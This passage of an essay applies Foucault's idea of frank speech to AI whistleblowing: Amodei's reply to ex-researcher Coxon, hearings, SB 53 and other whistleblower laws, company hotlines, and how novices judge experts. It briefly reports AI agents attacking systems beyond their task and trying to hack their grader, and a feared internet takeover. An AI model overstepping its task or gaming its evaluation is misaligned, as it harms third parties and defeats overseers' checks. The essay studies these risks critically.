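Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon, which is a rarer response. On 12 September 2026, four days after the thread, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On the same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him in its headline as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. With that remark, Amodei came close to conceding Coxon's charge that executives publicly play down their private fears, though he spread the blame across the industry.

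Amodei says two things convinced him that companies must slow down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, including at Anthropic. The second, which alarmed him, is the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

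His plan has three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

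Coxon had suggested that a solution might need a temporary ban on improving what models can do, but Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also objected to a private company launching the final phase of AI development on its own authority. paddo points out that under the first step, the only one Anthropic can take alone, the company still sets its own pace while the evaluators watch.

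paddo concludes that the two men agree on the diagnosis and differ on the remedy. Even this overstates the agreement. Coxon made two claims, that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic and OpenAI are behaving irresponsibly. Amodei accepts the danger, but he writes that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. He has accepted Coxon's warning and passed over the criticism, which was the part that made it parrhesia.

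### Acceptance or absorption

There is a good case that Amodei's agreement was real, because he changed his public position. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

OpenAI promised to take the first step too. Sam Altman replied to the essay that independent evaluators were a great idea and that OpenAI would also have them. The blogger Manton Reece quotes Altman's post in his own *Pacing the Frontier*.

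On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. He also outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from taking over all the work of improving AI, and pace development more generally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports two other passages, in which Amodei says that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A chief executive would have little reason to say this if he only wanted to quieten a critic.

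A leader's public agreement with a warning also protects people still at the company who share that view. After Amodei said on television that he mostly agreed with Coxon, Anthropic could hardly punish Evan Hubinger for saying the same on X.

The opposite reading is that Anthropic absorbed the warning and carried on. The essay may owe little to Coxon. Amodei had already signed the employees' statement in July, and paddo describes a coordinated launch involving four chief executives in one news cycle, which would be hard to organise in four days. Amodei may already have planned to say the things he and Coxon agreed on.

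Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because a government can impose serious penalties, and METR, the testing organisation that Amodei named as an example of an evaluator, has no such power behind it. This seems right, since METR's staff may be able to tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise but cannot force the company to keep its promises.

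Anthropic's planned share sale gave the company another use for the warning. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic warned in its filing for the sale that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity". Coxon saw that possibility as a reason to leave and to consider a ban. In the filing, it is a risk that investors accept when they buy the shares, and disclosing it helps protect the company if they complain later.

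Amodei has not moved towards a ban either. In his November essay he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but it is hard to hold him to that promise without knowing what would change his mind.

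Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. Lifland, who works with Daniel Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so slowing down alone would not be enough. He wants a pause as soon as possible, and then a serious attempt to negotiate an international deal. Development would resume, as slowly as the competition allowed, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

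Mowshowitz mainly objects to Anthropic's "race to the top", Amodei's name for the strategy of showing that careful practices can succeed commercially so that other companies copy them. Amodei admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". The reasoning he attacks is close to the reasoning Coxon gave for leaving.

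On 13 September paddo wrote that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair the day after the essay, but it now looks too harsh, since outsiders have access to Anthropic that they lacked in August. Amodei has accepted the danger and adopted the parts of a remedy that let Anthropic keep building. A delay that hurt Anthropic would be better evidence of acceptance, for example if it held back a model on its evaluators' advice while a competitor released a similar one. Amodei has at least agreed in public, so if things go badly he cannot say that nobody told him, which is the position Pericles wanted the Athenians to be in.

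Agreement also changes the critic's position. When a company denies a danger, its critic still has to prove that the danger exists. Once the company agrees, journalists and lawmakers can ask the company what to do, and it can answer with a detailed plan and a policy staff to promote it. Coxon, by contrast, had seven posts containing a tentative remedy.

### Congress and the New York City Council

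Members of Congress reacted to the thread within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on 11 September that dozens of them, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let a human shut down an AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. That proposal is at least as strong as anything Coxon had suggested, though paddo says Sanders was already drafting it. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI.

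The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency. The House had four more working days before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority. One of them, Representative Greg Landsman, called the issue "so straightforward" because everyone, including the industry, wanted regulation. But that shared call for regulation made it easy to miss a disagreement about the main point, which was whether companies could keep improving their models. A law that satisfied Amodei would let them do so, while the one Sanders described would not.

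A senior Democrat on one committee, who would speak only anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee, because it could learn about AI so that other members' staff wouldn't have to.

Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, along with Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them. Meta had already agreed. SpaceX's AI division ignored the council's requests until it received a subpoena, and *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that even then Menin's office did not expect it to send anyone.

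A hearing like this reverses the scene at Dionysius' court. The critic speaks at the invitation of an authority that can summon his former employer, who has to sit in the same room and answer questions. Menin said that whistleblowers deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard", and invited other employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. In effect, she was offering Pentheus' promise on behalf of a city council that was not the target of the criticism. That makes the promise easier to keep, but the council has limited control over what an employer in California does to its staff.

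ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that the insiders called for greater oversight. The companies did less well, judging by the headline of McDonough (2026), *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*. Jumaane Williams, the city's Public Advocate and an elected watchdog, asked the companies the most useful question, which was what guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, and why (New York City Public Advocate, *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS*, 2026). A company can easily agree with a warning in general terms, but an honest answer to Williams would show the limits of that agreement.

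The council was considering several bills at the time. Menin's own would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation. Others would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer in some circumstances, and would require independent checks on some systems before anyone deploys them in the city. None of the bills would cover the training of new models, which was Coxon's main worry.

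Congress had not passed a law on the most advanced AI by the start of December 2026, nearly three months after the thread. At the end of November, Amodei called his proposals an early outline of possible legislation, and on 2 December Mowshowitz was still discussing what a federal bill should contain. By Amodei's account, a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps like embedded evaluators to the whole industry. A law that followed his outline would partly meet Karpf's objection, because the state would back the evaluators. But in September Amodei had thought a dangerous swarm might be only six to twelve months away.

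## Laws and company channels that protect warnings

Parrhesia requires danger, so if a law reliably stopped companies from punishing employees who warn about AI, those employees could no longer practice parrhesia, at least towards their employers. This seems to count against either the law or the definition.

One of Foucault's own examples makes the problem less serious, because he still counted the herdsman's report in the *Bacchae* as parrhesia after Pentheus had promised not to punish him. A statute offers better protection than a king's promise, since an employee can go to court over it. But whistleblower laws cover only certain speakers, subjects and listeners. AI researchers still face a good deal of danger, especially when they engage in the kind of speech Foucault described.

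### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable to the public, because no government oversaw the companies effectively. Yet confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were legal.

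Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were all anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released most of its former employees from their promise not to criticise it, which may help explain why five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed gave their names.

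The signatories asked companies for four commitments. A company would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. It would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would let them do so publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that once a good anonymous process existed, employees should try it first.

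OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. But the signatories had also wanted a route to regulators and outside experts, which a hotline to the company's own staff does not provide.

A month later, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to waive their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion in rewards to some 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each.

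The complaint had a firm legal basis because an SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation. No similar federal rule protected an employee who wanted to report that a legal AI model was dangerous. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman that year about the allegedly illegal agreements, according to his office, and introduced a bill in 2025 to fill the gap.

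In July 2025, a coalition of whistleblowing organisations and AI safety groups asked AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how well the policies worked. Of the six companies the campaigners examined, only OpenAI had published its policy, and none of the major companies had published figures. One insider told the campaigners that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. This is a good reason to publish the policies, since an employee who asks to see one may reveal that she is thinking of using it.

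### What the rules cover

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds to the state's general whistleblower law, which lets any employee report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague who can investigate it. SB 53 also lets covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, report some dangers even when no law has been broken.

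Under SB 53, such a danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Covered employees may report such a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with the power to act.

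SB 53 makes the right to report violations more useful by also placing new legal duties on companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who sees the company ignore its own framework can now report a violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this extension of what employees can report as the law's major success.

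An employee who suffers a reprisal can sue and can ask a court for a temporary order against the company. Once she has shown that her report contributed to the reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule matters because employers seldom admit to punishing critics. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The rule would help her only if her objections had concerned a suspected violation of law or a catastrophic risk.

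California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer under SB 53, takes in that much about every eleven minutes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Grassley's bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. People could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member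 of Congress, or someone in the company with authority to act.

Someone who suffered a reprisal would complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if no decision came within 180 days, could take the case to a jury in federal court. A successful claimant would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. If the bill had been law in 2024, OpenAI could not have used its exit agreement to stop Daniel Kokotajlo from reporting such a danger to Congress, but it could still have used the agreement to stop him from talking to a newspaper.

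Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee the same day. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists that referral as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of that bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so the federal protections remained a proposal.

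Congress could also weaken the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, states could not enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" during that period. It is unclear whether this would include SB 53's whistleblower rules, and Congress has not passed the draft.

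In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act, with protection from 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe what they report, and they may go to the company or directly to an authority. If the employer then acts against them, it has to prove that it had other reasons.

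The directive also protects people who go public if they first told an authority and it took no appropriate action, usually within three months. They can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public, or to think that an authority would not deal with the matter. This protection comes close to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted, but it covers only breaches of the rules. It also probably does little for someone whose job and employer are in California.

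OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers more subjects than any of these laws. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version on 12 January. Employees may raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy with their manager, human resources, or the compliance and legal departments, or anonymously through a telephone line open since April 2024. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. They still may not reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. The announcement does not mention warnings to the press or the public, or say what an employee gets if OpenAI breaks the policy.

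All three sets of legal rules protect an employee who is reasonably mistaken, whereas Foucault's strict definition requires the parrhesiast to be right. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which covered employees may use if they believe in good faith that there is a danger. But they have a claim against retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no remedy under SB 53 when the company punishes her.

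### One post on X

Nora works on pretraining at a large AI company in San Francisco. She posts on X under her own name: "I think my company's course is reckless." She reveals no secrets, and neither she nor the company has broken any law. The company fires her the next day.

If Nora meant what she wrote and felt that she ought to say it, she is a good example of a parrhesiast. None of the rules clearly protects her. In California, she would have needed to report a violation or a specific danger to an official or someone inside the company. The federal bill does not cover public posts either, and the EU directive covers only reports of infringements. A policy like OpenAI's might help if it treated a post on X as a way of raising a concern, but the routes OpenAI lists are internal departments and government agencies. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political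 activities. Nora's lawyer might invoke that law if her post had supported a bill, but she would already have lost her job by then.

Nora would gain little by only changing who she sends the sentence to. SB 53 recognises the attorney general as a recipient, but she would still be reporting no violation and no specific danger. Writing to a senator would probably not help her under the federal bill either, because Bullock and Arnold expect the bill not to cover fears of highly speculative harm.

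Bullock and Arnold give an example in which a routine test shows that users can trick a new model into carrying out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and releases the model. If Nora reported the test result to the attorney general, SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk would not protect her, even if she worked on safety, because the damage is far below $1 billion and the rule excludes cyberattacks that a human directs. Under the federal bill, she would be reporting a substantial and specific danger, and the company could not lawfully dismiss her for it.

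Suppose instead that the company had promised, in the safety framework it published under SB 53, not to release such a model until the safeguards had passed a test. Releasing it anyway would break the law, so Nora could safely report it even though she works on pretraining. Employees can therefore use their company's written promises when they report a problem, but this also gives companies a reason to keep those promises vague, because it is harder to show that a vague promise was broken.

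California's law would not protect Nora if she did the same work as a contractor, and it does not protect the outside assessors whom AI companies have begun to let in. The federal bill and the EU directive both cover contractors.

If she posted about the broken promise on X instead of reporting it, she would again have no clear protection in California. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. If she attached the confidential test results, the company could also sue her. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it would not cover a public post.

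In the last version, the closest to Plato at the court of Dionysius, Nora tells the chief executive that his course is reckless. She has no violation or specific danger to report, so neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers her. OpenAI's policy seems to cover her, since it lets employees raise AI safety issues with their superiors and forbids retaliation. The only protection for the classic case of parrhesia is thus a promise by the listener, much like the one Pentheus gave the herdsman, and the company itself would judge whether it had kept that promise.

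The laws are written this way for good reasons. An official can check a test result but can do little with the word "reckless". Bullock and Arnold also warn that a very broad law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. That is a reason to exclude secrets from protection, but Nora's post didn't contain any.

### Whether a company can organise courage

In *Can we organize courage?*, Vandekerckhove and Langenberg (2012) doubt that setting up company channels for criticism is enough. They sum up Foucault's account of parrhesia as "me saying this". A company can avoid the criticism by looking only at "me", the person who spoke, or only at "this", treating the criticism as a set of factual claims to tick off. Either way, it ignores that someone thought the matter serious enough to take a risk.

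Their main addition to Foucault is the "parrhesiastic chain", which describes what happens after the first person has spoken. In a large organisation, the manager who hears a criticism usually cannot act on it alone and has to repeat it to someone more powerful. That manager needs courage too, and so does the next one. The chain breaks wherever one person decides to keep quiet, and a manager who doesn't want to take the risk has a strong motive not to hear the criticism in the first place.

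Vandekerckhove and Langenberg think procedures cannot replace this courage, because a procedure prepares a company only for criticism that somebody expected. On telephone hotlines, for example, staff assign every call to a category and pass on what management has asked to hear. Calls that fit nowhere go into "other", and Vandekerckhove and Langenberg seriously doubt that anyone reads them again. This is a guess, but it fits Nora's sentence well. OpenAI says that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential legal or policy violations, and "Our course is reckless" doesn't report either kind.

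In 2007 Langenberg interviewed eight people at a steel company, from blue-collar workers to directors. For more than twenty years, the company had rewarded employees for speaking openly, and they told her proudly that criticism was "in our genes". She presented the anonymised results to the board, which was pleased with them except for one employee's complaint that divisions did not share information freely and that this caused delays. The board immediately wanted to know who had said it, but she refused to tell them.

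In the third case, an employee of a communication technology firm in London accused the chief executive of sexual harassment. The firm could have paid the woman to leave, which its only human resources manager called the normal option. But the manager had herself heard the chief executive make crude sexual remarks. She told the company's lawyers about them and threatened to take the matter further, knowing that the firm might dismiss her too. The chief executive was eventually forced to leave. The firm then began to adopt more formal procedures, and Vandekerckhove and Langenberg worry that in a few years it may be as unreceptive to unexpected criticism as the steel company's board.

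The three cases illustrate an idea, and the paper does not compare companies that have good procedures with companies that have none. The London case also supports procedures more than the paper allows. Because the employee had made a formal complaint, the firm had to respond somehow, and the manager had something to push forward. Her courage then kept the firm from suppressing the complaint.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to share the reports from its anonymous channel with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. Because the law requires this, a compliance manager needs less courage to pass on bad news, but the directors still have to be willing to hear it, which no statute can ensure.

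Du Plessis is more suspicious of hotlines. In *Speaking Truth through Power* (2020), a study of internal hotlines in Denmark, he describes them as a management technique for containing, standardising and neutralising criticism. Employees now speak truth *through* power instead of *to* it, using a tool that belongs to management. The company decides what counts as a report, who reads it and when the matter is closed.

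But du Plessis argues that a hotline takes different forms depending on the *dispositive* that shapes it. Foucault used this term for, roughly, an arrangement of rules, institutions and techniques that steers what people do. A company that runs a hotline to catch thieves will sort calls by offence and look for culprits. A company that wants to find out what its staff are worried about could use the same telephone number but ask different questions. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of hotline a company has unless it publishes its policies and results, which is a reason to support the campaign for publishing them.

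Vandekerckhove and Langenberg, like du Plessis, are right that a channel can tame criticism, but that does not mean employees would be better off without one. A hotline harms employees only when the company treats raising a concern any other way as misconduct, as OpenAI seems to have done when it warned Leopold Aschenbrenner for sending his security memo to board members.

### Cheaper warnings

Legal protection also leaves much of the danger in place. Nora could win a case under the federal bill and still lose her friends at the company. She might wait 180 days for a decision from the Secretary of Labor and much longer for a trial. AI models change every few months, so the job she got back might be very different from the one she lost. The bill would forbid blacklisting, but she could rarely prove that a competitor had rejected her for speaking up. Foucault counts losing a friendship as a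 risk, so by his standard a protected whistleblower can still be a parrhesiast.

Even if the law did remove all danger, the public would probably gain, because officials would receive more warnings and would not care much whether the people who gave them were brave. Suppose ten employees know that their company has hidden an alarming test result, and each decides independently whether to report it. If harsh reprisals leave each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is just under 10 per cent. If protection raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one reports it rises to 65 per cent.

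The example assumes that the important information is a fact, such as a test result. Protection does less to encourage insiders to say that they think a lawful strategy is reckless, because the laws hardly cover such judgements, and someone like Nora will still need courage to express one. Society can therefore make facts safer to report and still have parrhesia from people who take risks to say what they think the facts mean.

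A harder problem is that the information may never reach the public. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in January 2027. These limits protect the employee and keep dangerous details secret. But according to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. A safety researcher in California could report a real catastrophic risk to the right official, reveal no secrets, and see nothing happen. If she then told the public, she would take much the same risk as those who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter.

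## The frank speaker and the certified expert

Most people who hear a warning about AI cannot check it, so they have to decide how far to trust the person giving it. They may trust a researcher because she took a risk to speak. They may also trust someone who contradicts her, because a university, a professional body or a prize committee vouches for that person's competence. Most societies rely on this kind of authority, certified expertise, for nearly everything, from bridges to vaccines.

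Foucault compared the frank speaker and the expert in his lecture of 1 February 1984, where he distinguished four modes of truth-telling, or roles from which a person claims to speak the truth. One of these, the technician, is close to a modern expert.

### Prophet, sage, technician and parrhesiast

| Mode | In whose name | About what | At what risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | A god, or someone else who is absent | Fate and the future | None that the role requires |
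| Sage | The sage's own | What exists and how the world is | None, since a sage may stay silent |
| Technician or teacher | The tradition of a craft | How to do something | None |
| Parrhesiast | The parrhesiast's own | How particular people live and behave | The listener's anger and its consequences |

In Harcourt's account of the lecture, the prophet passes on a god's words, often in riddles that listeners must interpret. The sage answers sparingly and can be just as obscure. Foucault's technicians include doctors, carpenters, shoemakers and gymnastics teachers, who can teach their skills without danger. Foucault, who had taught at the Collège de France for thirteen years, counted himself among them and told his audience that "you do not need courage to teach".

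The grammar teacher Foucault described at Berkeley is also a technician. Her pupils have good reason to believe her, but that reason doesn't depend on her courage. If she used the same knowledge to tell the headmaster, in front of the parents, that his speech was full of mistakes, she would come much closer to parrhesia.

One person can play several of these roles. In *The Courage of Truth*, Foucault found all four in Socrates. He also thought that medieval preaching combined the prophet with the parrhesiast, while the universities combined the sage with the teacher. In modern societies, he said, parrhesia survives only in combination with one of the other roles. A revolutionary, for example, speaks like a prophet about the future but like a parrhesiast when criticising existing society.

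Foucault saw the same possibility in science. Scientists normally speak as technicians, but they take on the parrhesiast's role when they criticise prejudices, accepted knowledge or dominant institutions. He added that science cannot avoid such criticism as it develops. That seems too generous, since most scientific papers offend nobody. But *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* fits his description of the role well. It assembled published findings about large language models, which is technical work, and Google did not welcome its conclusions.

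### Courage and credentials

Suppose an AI company promises to test every new model for its ability to attack computer networks, then releases one without testing it. An employee says so on X under her own name, and an accredited auditor whom the company has allowed to inspect its records says so in a report.

The auditor's readers believe him because his organisation trained him, reviewed his earlier work and would lose business if he were careless. The employee's readers believe her partly because of what she could lose, but they also need to think that she was in a position to know. Nancy Luxon's *Truthfulness, risk, and trust in the late lectures of Michel Foucault* (2004) finds a similar sequence in Foucault's lectures, in which the truth-teller first has to establish an independent authority, then is tested under risk, and finally gains the audience's trust. The employee also depends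 on an institution, because her job at the company put her in a position to know, even if the company did nothing else for her credibility.

Other auditors can check the auditor's work by searching the same records. The public relies on them to do so, because an outsider can seldom tell a good audit from a bad one. But almost anyone can form a view of the employee's courage by finding out what she risked. Her courage only helps the public judge whether she is sincere, and she may be sincere but wrong, for example because she looked in the wrong folder.

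If the auditor fell ill, a colleague could finish the report without making it less valuable. Nobody can replace the employee in the same way. If a famous friend posted her text, readers would get the same information, but the friend would not be risking her job or speaking from her experience, so Foucault's formula, "I am the one who thinks this", would no longer fit.

An auditor misuses his authority if he cites his title to support claims outside his competence, or words a finding to please the company that gave him access. The employee misuses hers if she treats her sacrifice as an argument, for example by answering a technical objection with a reminder of what she gave up, though her admirers are probably more likely to do this than she is.

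Repeated errors or the loss of his organisation's backing would ruin the auditor. His private character matters less, since a cardiologist who cheats at cards can still read a heart scan. The employee might survive an honest mistake, but a lie about her motives would harm her badly, which is why the dispute over Jacob Coxon's publicity firm matters. She can also lose her special authority by succeeding, because once she has a secure income and a large following, she may risk nothing by giving another warning. Readers will then have to judge it by what she knows.

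### Choosing between experts

Plato's *Laches* already discusses how to recognise an expert. Socrates suggests asking who taught the person. Laches objects that some people become more skilled without teachers than with them. Socrates agrees, but says that such people should be able to show some good work.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice cannot judge. He proposes five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

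Novices usually cannot tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true, but they can watch how experts debate it. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that someone is a trained debater.

He is also wary of counting heads. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement gives a novice no more reason to believe it than the guru's word alone. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that a new AI model can escape from its test environment. Xu, an expert, has a 60 per cent chance of believing H if it is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. Learning that Xu believes H should therefore double a novice's odds on it. When another expert, Yates, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by this ratio:

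P(Yates believes H, given that Xu does and H is true) ÷ P(Yates believes H, given that Xu does and H is false)

If Yates copies everything Xu says, both probabilities are 1, and so is their ratio. The ratio is also 1 if Yates copies Xu 80 per cent of the time whether or not Xu is right. If Yates ran separate tests and is as reliable as Xu, the ratio is 2. A novice who first gave H a 10 per cent chance should raise it to about 18 per cent if Yates copied Xu and to about 31 per cent if Yates worked independently.

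Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who backed Coxon's thread, fall between these cases. They work on safety at the same company and have probably read many of the same documents, but each does his own research and might have noticed if Coxon was wrong. Their support therefore adds some evidence for Coxon's claims, though less than support from three people who had never met.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he says that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might sometimes be informative, because if people choose their guides carefully, having many followers is some evidence that a guide is reliable. That would help little with AI, where people often choose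 whom to follow because they already share that person's hopes or fears.

To show how interests can affect experts, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since an interest can influence an honest person's judgement. The same suspicion applies to a safety study by a company about to sell shares, and to a critic whose salary comes from a foundation that fears AI.

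Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for judging experts. A novice cannot calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Some forecasts about AI can be checked the same way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei worried that a dangerous swarm of AI agents might be six to twelve months away, and by the following autumn any newspaper reader will know whether one has appeared. A forecast of human extinction could not be confirmed this way, because nobody would be left to see that it was right.

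*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and recommends giving up Goldman's problem. It agrees that novices do badly at settling technical disputes for themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them a better justified view. Goldman offers his tests as possible solutions and does not claim to have answered the sceptic. The tests seem most useful for ruling out people such as a commentator who has never worked on AI and has been wrong for years.

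### Experts without certificates

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists tried to work out what to do about the sheep. Local farmers knew how the animals grazed and how rainwater behaved on the hills. They had kept sheep near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

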